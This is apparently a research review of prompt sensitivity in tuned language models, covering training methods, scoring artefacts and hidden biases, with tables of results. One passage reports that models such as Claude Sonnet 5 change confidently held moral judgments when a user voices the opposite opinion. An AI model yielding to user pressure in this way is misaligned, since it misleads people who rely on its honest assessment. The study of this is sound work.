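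Sadrieh applied the contrastive loss at the end of the prompt. In the two small models, the internal states for rewordings of the same question were then clearly more similar to each other than to those for other questions, with a similarity difference of 0.61. The answers didn't become more stable, though, and the average score fell by 0.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.4 points for Qwen3 0.6B. Making the internal states of equivalent prompts more similar is evidently not enough to make the answers consistent.

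PPCL gave the two Llama models the most consistent output probabilities of any method on the tasks and templates used in training, but it lost this advantage on new ones. Sun, Shaib and Wallace had more success with a similar penalty, but they trained only a soft prompt for models that were already instruction-tuned. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's extra settings, so CoIN might work better with different settings.

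### When wordings pull the weights in different directions

In a thesis, Sadrieh looks for the difficulty in the training updates. For each template, training computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

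If five templates each moved every weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94% of the weights. The 57% is well below that, so the templates agree far more than they would by chance, but they still partly cancel one another out.

Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, merges the gradients by discarding the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient, choosing the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averaging only the values with that sign. Suppose three templates give a weight the values 0.6, 0.3 and −0.6. The positive values have the larger total, so Prompt-TIES averages 0.6 and 0.3 to get 0.45, while a plain average of all three would give 0.1. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of by size.

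To measure the result, Sadrieh computed how much the score on each question varied between templates, leaving out questions that the model never answered well. For the two small models, the test results were:

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, average score | Llama 3.2 1B, variance | Qwen3 0.6B, average score | Qwen3 0.6B, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled templates | 0.522 | 0.114 | 0.548 | 0.124 |
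| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.541 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.063 | 0.540 | 0.056 |

The variance fell by roughly half, but scores dropped by 2 to 4 points for Llama and by less than 1 point for Qwen. The method also needs more memory because it keeps a separate gradient for every template. The gap between the best and worst templates shrank only slightly, so the drop in variance came mostly from individual questions whose answers had changed with the template.

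Prompt-TIES largely lost its advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For Qwen3 8B, the variance was 0.034 with Prompt-TIES and 0.033 with shuffled templates. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA's updates don't combine well weight by weight, but model size and training method changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

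The advantage also nearly disappeared in the small models when Sadrieh scored them by which of the listed answers they assigned the highest probability. Prompt-TIES then lowered the variance by only 8% for Llama 3.2 1B and 2% for Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that this scoring hides sensitivity because it gives the model the possible answers, which users don't do. That is a fair reason to prefer written answers as the main test, but the small reductions also suggest that Prompt-TIES mostly stabilised how the models wrote their answers and did little to stabilise which option they ranked highest.

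### Misspelled and scrambled instructions

Users' requests are often messier than templates, which are usually tidy. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four base models on about 123,000 instructions, some or all of which they had damaged. They did this by removing common words such as "the", by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding misspellings. One damaged instruction changed from "Translate the sentence into French" to "Translate sentence French". They left the rest of the input and the response unchanged.

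They also tested the untuned base models, which makes this one of the few experiments that can compare sensitivity before and after instruction tuning. Here are the scores for three of the models on BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell gives the score with clean test instructions, the score when every instruction was damaged, and the drop in brackets:

| Model | Base | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on damaged instructions |
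|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.7 → 54.9 (11.8) | 66.8 → 50.6 (16.2) | 66.6 → 53.8 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.7 → 68.1 (14.6) | 83.8 → 70.8 (13.0) | 83.6 → 70.8 (12.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.3 → 68.1 (10.2) | 81.8 → 70.1 (11.7) | 81.7 → 70.8 (10.9) |

Ordinary instruction tuning made Qwen 2.5 7B more sensitive to damaged instructions. Training on damaged instructions removed most of that increase but did not make the model more robust than its base version. In the two larger models, the performance drop from damaged instructions changed by less than two points either way. The three worked examples in each prompt probably help explain why the base models were so robust.

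The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are hard to interpret. The Qwen 7B base model's score fell from 79.9 to 12.5 when a quarter of the test instructions were damaged, then rose to 42.7 when all of them were. Damaging more instructions should not raise the score, so a scoring problem seems likely. On MMLU, models tuned on damaged instructions generally scored within about a point of those tuned on clean ones.

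Training on damaged instructions did little harm to performance on clean test questions. When Alajrami and colleagues shuffled every word of the training instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9 after training on the originals. They suggest that the model could infer the task from the input. As with Choi's experiment, this kind of robustness might come partly from relying less on the instruction, which would be a disadvantage when only the instruction identifies the task.

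Some of the damage changes what a question means. In one test question, replacing a word turned "Which sentence has the correct adjective order" into "Which sentence has the following adjective order". The tuned Llama 70B then chose the wrong option, but the damaged question no longer specifies which order is wanted, so a model that kept giving the original answer would be guessing what the user had meant to ask.

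### Do the gains reach new kinds of rewording?

Training helps much more with wordings that resemble the training data. Sadrieh tested the same models on new examples from the training tasks, using the training templates, and on new tasks with new templates. This table gives the gap in points between the best and worst templates, comparing only templates that expect the same answers. "One" means training used the first template for each dataset, and "several" means it used shuffled templates.

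| Model | Training tasks: one | Training tasks: several | New tasks: one | New tasks: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.1 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.2 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.4 | 18.3 | 13.6 | 13.1 |

Training with several templates cut the gap between the best and worst templates by about two thirds on the training tasks in three of the models. On new tasks, it cut the gap by about 40% in two models and made little difference to Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh advises caution about Qwen3 8B because the LoRA set-up left its output layer untrained. In Llama 3.2 1B the gap grew, but only because scores improved more with the best template than with the worst. The worst template's score still rose from 0.396 to 0.456, so a user of that model would do better with the multi-template version.

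The new tasks differ from the training tasks in more than their wording, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar phrasing. Testing new templates on the training tasks would help separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of the other differences.

Training on varied templates also offers limited protection against a phrase that none of the templates contains. When Suzuki and colleagues added "without generating unrelated text" to instructions for FLAN-tuned models and varied the noun in that phrase, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 1.3 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, 6.7 in the 11-billion and 19.8 in the 20-billion. The largest model comes from a different family, so size may not fully explain the difference, but a larger model clearly didn't guarantee better protection.

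There is less evidence on whether training on one kind of wording change reduces sensitivity to another. Sadrieh's experiments vary templates but not typos. Alajrami and colleagues used the same six kinds of damage in training and testing, so their gains might not extend to careful paraphrases. The Llama 2 model tuned only on FLAN gives some reason to doubt such transfer, since it became much less sensitive than its base model to multiple-choice templates but more sensitive to typos. A stronger test would train separate copies of one base model on templates, paraphrases or typos alone, then test every copy on all three.

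## When the scoring method creates the difference

Prompt-TIES, the training method in Sadrieh's thesis, made two small models' written answers more stable across templates, but it made almost no difference when the score came from the probabilities the models gave the listed answers. So the result of a sensitivity test depends partly on how the researcher marks a model's output right or wrong, and scoring alone can produce differences between wordings.

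### Three ways to read an answer

In *forced-choice scoring*, the model never writes anything. The program gives it the prompt, looks up the probability of each option as the continuation, and records the likeliest option as the answer:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{o}\ \sum_{t}\ln P(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of option $o$. If the options are single letters, the sum has one term. This method always returns an answer, even when the model would rarely write any of the options.

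In *free generation*, the model writes an answer that then has to be interpreted. A simple way to do this is pattern matching, in which a program searches the text for a fixed form, such as a letter after "The answer is", and compares what it finds with the answer key. If it finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong or invalid.

The third method gives the response to a second language model, the *judge*, along with the question and the correct answer. The judge decides whether the response and the correct answer mean the same thing.

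Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the largest planet, with Mars as option A and Jupiter as option B. One wording of the instruction is "Select one of the options" and another is "Choose the right planet". Neither specifies whether the model should reply with a letter or a name.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | B | Jupiter |
| Probability of "A" as the first token | 0.02 | 0.004 |
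| Probability of "B" as the first token | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| Forced-choice scoring | Right | Wrong |
| Pattern that looks for a letter | Right | Wrong |
| Judge | Right | Right |

The model can answer the question correctly with either wording. After the second wording, nearly all the probability goes to "Jupiter", so forced-choice scoring compares the small probabilities left for the letters. The pattern fails because the text contains no letter.

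Tuned models are prone to a mismatch between their first-token probabilities and their written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 7B chat assigns the highest first-token probability to one option but writes another. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring was more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were, and more biased towards particular options. First-token scoring made more sense for early base models because, as *Look at the Text* explains, they followed instructions so poorly that researchers often couldn't interpret what they wrote.

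### Twelve templates, scored twice

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each. Four of the models were open (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first scored the answers by the traditional methods, using option probabilities for multiple-choice questions and pattern matching for most of the rest. Then they had the models write their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge them.

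The biggest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With option probabilities, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. Twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 0.036, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

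It is strange for a model that gets 90% with one template to get 25% with another, which is the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. A possible reason can be seen in one of the templates, which tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probability of an option letter straight after the prompt is a poor indicator of which option it would choose.

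The order of the models also became more stable. This table gives the average rank correlation between templates, using the same models for both scores in each row:

| Benchmark | Models | Traditional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

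On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order still varied a good deal between templates. On MATH, using the judge made no difference because the pattern matching was already good. The program simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. The scoring for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, was much cruder. It counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the correct answer was "50 years".

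For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changes two things at once. The models wrote their answers instead of having their probabilities read, and a judge replaced the fixed rule. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 0.28 to 0.005 came from the judge. Scoring the same written answers with a pattern match would have separated the two effects.

The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B chat, where the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, evidently because traditional scoring had missed many right answers.

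Judges can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used two equivalent prompts to ask a judge which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and checking an answer against a key is easier than choosing between two responses. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, six of the seven standard deviations barely changed. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did, so even with an answer key, the choice of judge could make a model look four times as sensitive.

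### The 27% that still changed

To check the judge, three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Gemma 2 had answered the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1-mini the others, each question with all twelve templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On 73% of the questions, the model's answers were either all right or all wrong across the templates.

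Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness. But on the other 27%, about 80 of the 300 questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. The share varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions where correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 20% |
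| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 48% |

This way of counting makes sensitivity look large, because one odd template out of twelve is enough to count a question as changed. The chance that two randomly chosen templates disagree is much smaller. Hua and colleagues report agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa, which is related to that chance, $D$, by

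$$\kappa=1-\frac{D}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the overall share of right answers. Since $2p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.5, their combined kappa of 0.81 means that $D$ is at most about 9%. A user who switched from one template to another would rarely see a right answer become wrong, or the reverse.

Some of the 27% may not come from wording. If the students' majority verdict was wrong on 1% of answers, and the errors were independent, about 11% of questions would have at least one wrong verdict among their twelve answers. This is a bigger worry for NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed, than for ARC-Challenge, where they almost never did. On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, so the 32% isn't purely an effect of wording.

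Other features of the check make the models look more stable than they are. A model that is always wrong on a question counts as consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini got only 15.7% of their SimpleQA questions right. If its accuracy was similar here, then of the questions it got right with at least one template, it got at least 45% wrong with another. The SimpleQA templates also only add a sentence before the question, which is a mild form of rewording.

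Better scoring doesn't remove sensitivity to how the questions themselves are worded. Faghih and colleagues graded every version of a question by the same rules and still found many changes when they reworded the questions. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but in the worst case, a model's answers to different versions of a question got conflicting grades for 47% of the questions.

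A judge of correctness, like the ProSA score, also misses a change from one wrong answer to another. Faghih and colleagues therefore scored the maths problems a second time, treating each different wrong number as a different answer. The models that had looked stable when scored only on correctness then showed more variation. Questions with no answer key, such as those in opinion surveys, can't be scored for correctness, so the researcher has to compare the answers with one another.

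### A rise that depends on the scoring

Training can appear to raise sensitivity with one scoring method and not with another. Choi found this in a product-search experiment, separate from the passage-ranking one, which used label probabilities throughout. Qwen3 8B, already a tuned model, read a shopper's query and a product description and had to answer "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Choi trained copies of it on 20,000 examples with one of two instructions and tested them with ten wordings. In free generation, the model wrote at most six tokens, and a program checked whether the text began with one of the labels. In forced-choice scoring, the label with the higher probability won. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the ten wordings:

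| Scoring | Before training | After, first instruction | After, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Sensitivity rose after both kinds of training when measured with free generation, but when measured with forced choice, it fell after one and stayed about the same after the other. Average accuracy was almost identical under the two methods.

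Badly formatted answers can't be the main explanation, because 99.8% of the written answers began with a valid label. The two methods can disagree even when every label is valid. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Irrelevant" into "Ir" and "relevant" but keeps "Relevant" whole. If "Ir" has a probability of 0.50 and "Relevant" has a probability of 0.48, the model writes "Irrelevant" because "Ir" is the more likely first token. But if "relevant" follows "Ir" with a probability of 0.9, the whole label "Irrelevant" has a probability of 0.45, so forced choice picks "Relevant". Choi doesn't identify the cause, but small differences like this would matter most when the model is close to undecided.

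The differences in sensitivity are small. The accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests that the test had 600 items. The largest rise, 0.005, would then be equivalent to three items. Choi calculated margins of error for the ranking experiment but not for this one.

Part of the rise also comes from including the two training instructions among the ten test wordings. Training on the first instruction raised accuracy with that wording by 5.5 points, compared with an average of 1.6 points over all ten. Without those two wordings, the standard deviation of the published averages under free generation falls from 0.0129 to 0.0068 after training on the first instruction and rises slightly, to 0.0137, after training on the second. The figures after training are a little too low because they are computed from averages over three training runs. Under forced choice, the standard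 deviation falls from 0.0138 to 0.0059 after training on the first instruction and to 0.0097 after training on the second. On wordings not used in training, both methods therefore show that training on the first instruction reduced sensitivity, but they still give opposite results for the second.

### When the format is part of the request

If a user asks for a single label and gets a paragraph, a lenient judge may mark the answer right, but a program that needs only the label can't use it. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) reports that rewording a request can cause this failure. Liu and Meng wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five small models at temperature zero. When the original request asked for only a label or choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the responses to these variants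 contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as drifting away from the allowed answers entirely.

Those two figures add up to 100%, with no separate share for responses that gave a valid but incorrect label, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes. Liu and Meng also searched for the label as a whole word, so a response that calls a review "favourable" when the label is "positive" would fail. Hua and colleagues describe the same artefact, but such a response is a real failure for a program that needs the word "positive".

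Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the choice of label and the format separately. Eight tuned models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. They had to return the category as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, along with a supporting quotation and three key phrases from the text. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote one original prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each three times. In five of the models, the share of responses with readable JSON stayed above 84% throughout. In two others it collapsed with some of the paraphrases:

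| Prompt | Asks for the key phrases as a "list" | Qwen 2.5 7B, readable JSON | Llama 3 8B, readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Paraphrase 1 | No | 31.2% | 14.8% |
| Paraphrase 2 | Yes | 97.9% | 27.8% |
| Paraphrase 3 | No | 30.9% | 96.0% |

Qwen nevertheless chose the same category as with the original prompt at least 94% of the time. Random variation can't explain the collapse, since Qwen's JSON was readable in all three runs of the original prompt for 98.4% of the items. For one item about golf, Qwen correctly answered "Sports" to both the original prompt and the first paraphrase, but in its response to the paraphrase it left out the square brackets around the three key phrases, which made the JSON unreadable.

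Those brackets mark a list, and only the first and third paraphrases omit the word "list". Qwen failed with exactly those two, so the paraphrases may have removed a useful instruction as well as changing the wording. Llama 3 doesn't follow this pattern, because it failed with the second paraphrase and succeeded with the third. All four prompts asked for JSON, so an unreadable response is a failure in every case.

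The artefact view is therefore right about a model's knowledge, but it doesn't fully account for what users get. A person reading a chat loses little if the model answers "Jupiter" instead of "B", but software that expects the letter will miss the answer.

### Which model the scoring favours

Hua and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning reduced sensitivity. They do show that the choice of scoring method could decide a comparison with a base model. Llama 2 7B chat had a standard deviation of 14.1 points with traditional scoring and 1.8 with the judge. If its base model had a standard deviation of 5 points with both methods, tuning would appear to nearly triple sensitivity under traditional scoring but reduce it by almost two thirds under the judge.

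Forced-choice scoring tends to favour the base model, which doesn't have to produce a usable answer. It can also give the wrong result for a tuned model that has learned to begin its answer with a sentence. The survey experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues has a similar weakness, because they kept only single-token answers that were valid letters, and the largest Llama 2 chat model usually began its answers some other way. Forced choice can also favour the tuned model if its option probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that any effect of wording hardly shows.

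Scoring by pattern matching usually favours the tuned model, which has learned to answer in the requested form. If a base model produces that form after some wordings and not after others, its score will change even if its preferred answer stays the same. But if it almost never produces the form, it will score near zero with every wording and look stable. Leaving out the invalid answers doesn't make the comparison fair, because the answers that remain may come from different questions under each wording.

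A judge removes many of these differences, but base models may be harder to judge. A base model can give the right answer and then add another question and answer of its own, so a judge told to consider only the final answer might grade the wrong one. Cutting the text off after the first answer would help. It would also help to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for the base and tuned models, since its accuracy may differ between them.

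## Whether tuning removes the sensitivity or hides it

Suppose that a researcher scores a base model and its tuned version fairly, and the tuned model's answers change less when the wording changes. Tuning may have weakened the influence of the wording. But the influence could also be as strong as before and hidden from the test, which can happen in three ways:

- *Saturation*: the model is too sure of its answers for a push from the wording to show.
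- *Unstable computation*: the wording changes how the model arrives at an answer, but the answer comes out the same.
- *Displaced bias*: the answers depend on a feature of the question that the test never varies.

Most of the evidence comes from studies that do not compare base and tuned models, so it gives stronger support for the claim that sensitivity can be hidden than for the claim that tuning hides it.

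### How firm answers hide an influence

Huang describes a model's answers to moral dilemmas with three numbers. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for a greater good and the other follows the rule. The probability of choosing the first course under two forms of the question is

$$p_{\pm}=\sigma\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The model's stance $\theta$ runs from −1 (firmly for the rule) to 1 (firmly for the greater good). Its susceptibility $m$ is how far the form of the question shifts that stance. The width $s$ sets how gradually the choice changes with stance, so when $s$ is small, a small change in stance can switch the model from one near-certain answer to the other.

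Here is what happens with $m=0.2$:

| Stance $\theta$ | Width $s$ | Probability, form 1 | Probability, form 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.646 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.450 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.88 |

The two forms shift a stance of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3. Both are positive, so a smaller $s$ pushes both probabilities towards 1 and the gap disappears. The same forms shift a stance of 0.1 to 0.3 and −0.1. These have opposite signs, so a smaller $s$ widens the gap by pushing one probability towards 1 and the other towards 0.

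If tuning did nothing except reduce $s$ from 0.5 to 0.05, the measured change in sensitivity would depend on the test questions. The average gap would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 if stances were spread evenly from −1 to 1, but would fall from 0.12 to almost nothing if the test had only clear-cut questions, with stances below −0.5 or above 0.5.

Two measures avoid the problem. The first is whether the answer changes between the two forms when the program always takes the likelier answer. It changes exactly when $\theta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$, whatever $s$ is. The second is the gap in log odds between the two forms. The log odds of an answer are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which here equal $(\theta\pm m)/s$, so the gap is $2m/s$ for every question. In this example it would rise from 0.8 to 8, even on the clear-cut questions where the gap in probability vanishes.

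### Estimating the influence behind the answers

Answer probabilities reveal only the ratios $\theta/s$ and $m/s$, because doubling $\theta$, $m$ and $s$ together would leave every probability unchanged. Huang therefore measured the stance separately, by asking each model to rate how acceptable each course of action is. If a model gives one course 7 out of 10 and the other 2, its stance is 0.5. Each stance is an average over 24 versions of the rating question, which differ in scale, wording and direction. The ratings also depended somewhat on the version, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21, compared with effects of up to 0.91 from the form of a yes-or-no question.

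The experiment covered ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. It used 1.35 million calls, but the main analysis covered only 18 dilemmas, and Huang calculated the margins of error by resampling the dilemmas.

These are some of the fitted values for the effect of the answer word, where a negative $m$ is a pull towards "no":

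| Model | $m$ (95% interval) | $s$ | Dilemmas near an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.09) | 0.30 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.00) | 0.05 | 3 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.00) | 0.03 | 7 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.29) | 0.38 | 17 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | −0.17 (−0.22 to −0.12) | 0.14 | 13 of 18 |

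GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 5 all looked almost unaffected on average, but Huang interprets them differently. GPT-5.4 mini counts as robust because nearly every dilemma was close to an even split, where an effect of the wording would have been visible. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fit suggests a hidden influence. Its ratio $m/s$ is −1.19, which would move the choice on an evenly balanced dilemma from 77% to 23%. The result for Opus 5 is unresolved because its choices switch so abruptly that the data provide little information about $m/s$.

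Neither the "robust" nor the "hidden" verdict is strongly supported. The interval for GPT-5.4 mini includes −0.12, about the size of the effect Huang detected in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.11). According to the supplement, a result compatible with zero doesn't show that there is no effect. The evidence for hidden influence in Gemini 3 Flash comes mostly from three dilemmas, and its interval almost reaches zero.

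Results from Haiku 4.5 show how hard it can be to tell whether sensitivity went away. With reasoning switched on, $m$ fell by 59%, but $m/s$ hardly changed, going from −1.11 to −1.21. The answer word could reverse the more likely choice on fewer dilemmas, which helps someone who asks only once. On an evenly balanced dilemma, though, the word shifted the odds as much as before. Part of the fall in $m$ may also reflect a change in scale, because the standard deviation of the model's stances fell from 0.48 to 0.37. Switching on reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so this isn't an effect of tuning, but tuning could lower $m$ and $s$ together in the same way.

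The width $s$ does not depend only on the sampling temperature, since it ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every call used a temperature of 1. Huang compared sampled answers with the underlying token probabilities in two open models and found effective temperatures of 1.00 and 0.90. The models' $s$ values were 0.30 and 0.27, and fell by about half when the models reasoned.

To test the three-number description, Huang used the Haiku fit to predict results on ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes-or-no answers. The predicted average effect of the answer word was −0.44, and the observed effect was −0.49. For the order of the options, the predicted effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have done better for option order. The description seems good enough for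 comparing averages, but not for predicting which question a rewording will affect.

### Near-certain answers can still flip

A saturated model can still be unstable. Kang gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small tuned model, 18 pairs of questions and asked each pair in both orders. Ten pairs came from old opinion polls, three were copies with the names swapped, and five were new. Kang counted a pair as saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs met that threshold. When Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the poll, seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated.

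Question order nevertheless had large effects. For each pair, Kang added up how much the answer to each question changed when that question came second instead of first. The total, which can be as high as 2, was about 0.15 in the Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore and exceeded 0.4 in 13 of the model's 18 pairs. When the context changed a near-certain answer, the model often became nearly certain of the opposite answer, as in the last row of the table with $m=0.2$.

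Swapping the letters of the answer options also affected the results, and unlike changing the order of two questions in one conversation, it is a pure rewording. For one pair of questions, the total order effect was 1.46 with the letters one way round and 0.03 with them swapped.

Saturation also undermined Kang's test, which compares how likely a pair of answers is to disagree under each question order. In human polls, this chance is about the same in either order. In the Clinton and Gore poll, for example, it was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. When a model is nearly certain of both answers, the chance is close to 0 or 1, so the comparison reveals little about how the model forms its answers. One question pair passed only because neither answer changed with the order. Kang therefore recommends checking for saturation before running the test.

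Huang and Zhang found that a user's disagreement can change a model's answer even when that answer never varied between samples. They sampled each model's view of 240 short moral stories 21 times, then had a user state the opposite opinion fairly confidently. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's samples had been most divided, the user's opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 92 percentage points. Where all 21 samples had agreed, it still raised the rate by 17.5 points. Because the samples agreed on most stories, those stories accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Disagreement from a user influences answers much more strongly than a paraphrase does, so these effect sizes don't apply to paraphrasing.

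### A bias that the test doesn't vary

When a model answers "yes", it is choosing a particular word, an affirmative answer and often the option printed first. Huang varied these features independently to find out which of them make each model more or less likely to choose an answer.

The starting point is a pair of questions, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", about the same action. As with Braun's agree and disagree questions, half of a consistent model's answers should be Yes. The excess of Yes answers is

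$$d=P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{approve})+P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{oppose})-1$$

which runs from −1 (always No) to 1 (always Yes). Measuring $d$ once with the options printed as "yes or no" and once as "no or yes" separates the word from its position:

$$b_{\text{word}}=\frac{d_{\text{yes first}}+d_{\text{no first}}}{2},\qquad b_{\text{position}}=\frac{d_{\text{yes first}}-d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a $d$ of −0.91 with "yes" first, so it said Yes less than 5% of the time. Its word effect was −0.70 and its position effect −0.21, so with "no" first $d$ was −0.49 and the model said Yes about 26% of the time. It chose "yes" less often than "no" in both orders, and chose each word more often when it was printed last. These figures are less certain than most others because only 43% of the planned sets of answers were complete and readable.

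The calculation can't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, where A stood for yes and B for no or the other way round. Crossing the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. What remains is a preference for affirming, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*. It uses the same scale as $d$. These are results for five models without reasoning:

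| Model | $d$ with "yes" first | Verdict attachment, A and B (95% interval) | Verdict attachment, + and − |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.12) | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | 0.42 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.01 | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.40) | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.07 | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) | −0.10 |

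A researcher who compared only the yes-or-no answers would rate GPT-5.6 Luna among the most consistent models. But when it answered with letters, Luna affirmed 71% of the time instead of 50%, so it must often have both approved and opposed the same action. GPT-5.4 mini, which looked robust to the answer word, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Sonnet 5's preference is harder to interpret because it disappeared when plus and minus signs replaced the letters. Luna's preference appeared with all five sets of labels and at all three levels of reasoning.

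It isn't clear whether this bias is present but hidden in ordinary yes-or-no questions. A model biased toward affirming should say Yes too often, and Luna didn't. Perhaps Luna also has a bias against the word "yes" that roughly cancels the first. Or perhaps the bias toward affirming arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into an arbitrary label, in which case it wouldn't affect answers to a plain yes-or-no question.

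The size of the effect also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the experiment on Luna, but instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", rewrote each question so that Yes meant choosing the opposite action. Verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while the word effect went from −0.03 to −0.29. The 0.42 therefore describes one model and one pair of verbs. The change also illustrates displacement, because each way of reversing the question revealed a bias that the other did not.

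Reasoning also changed some measures but not others. As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to low to high, $d$ stayed at about −0.08 while verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect (from −0.13 to −0.02) but had no clear effect on the pull of the answer word.

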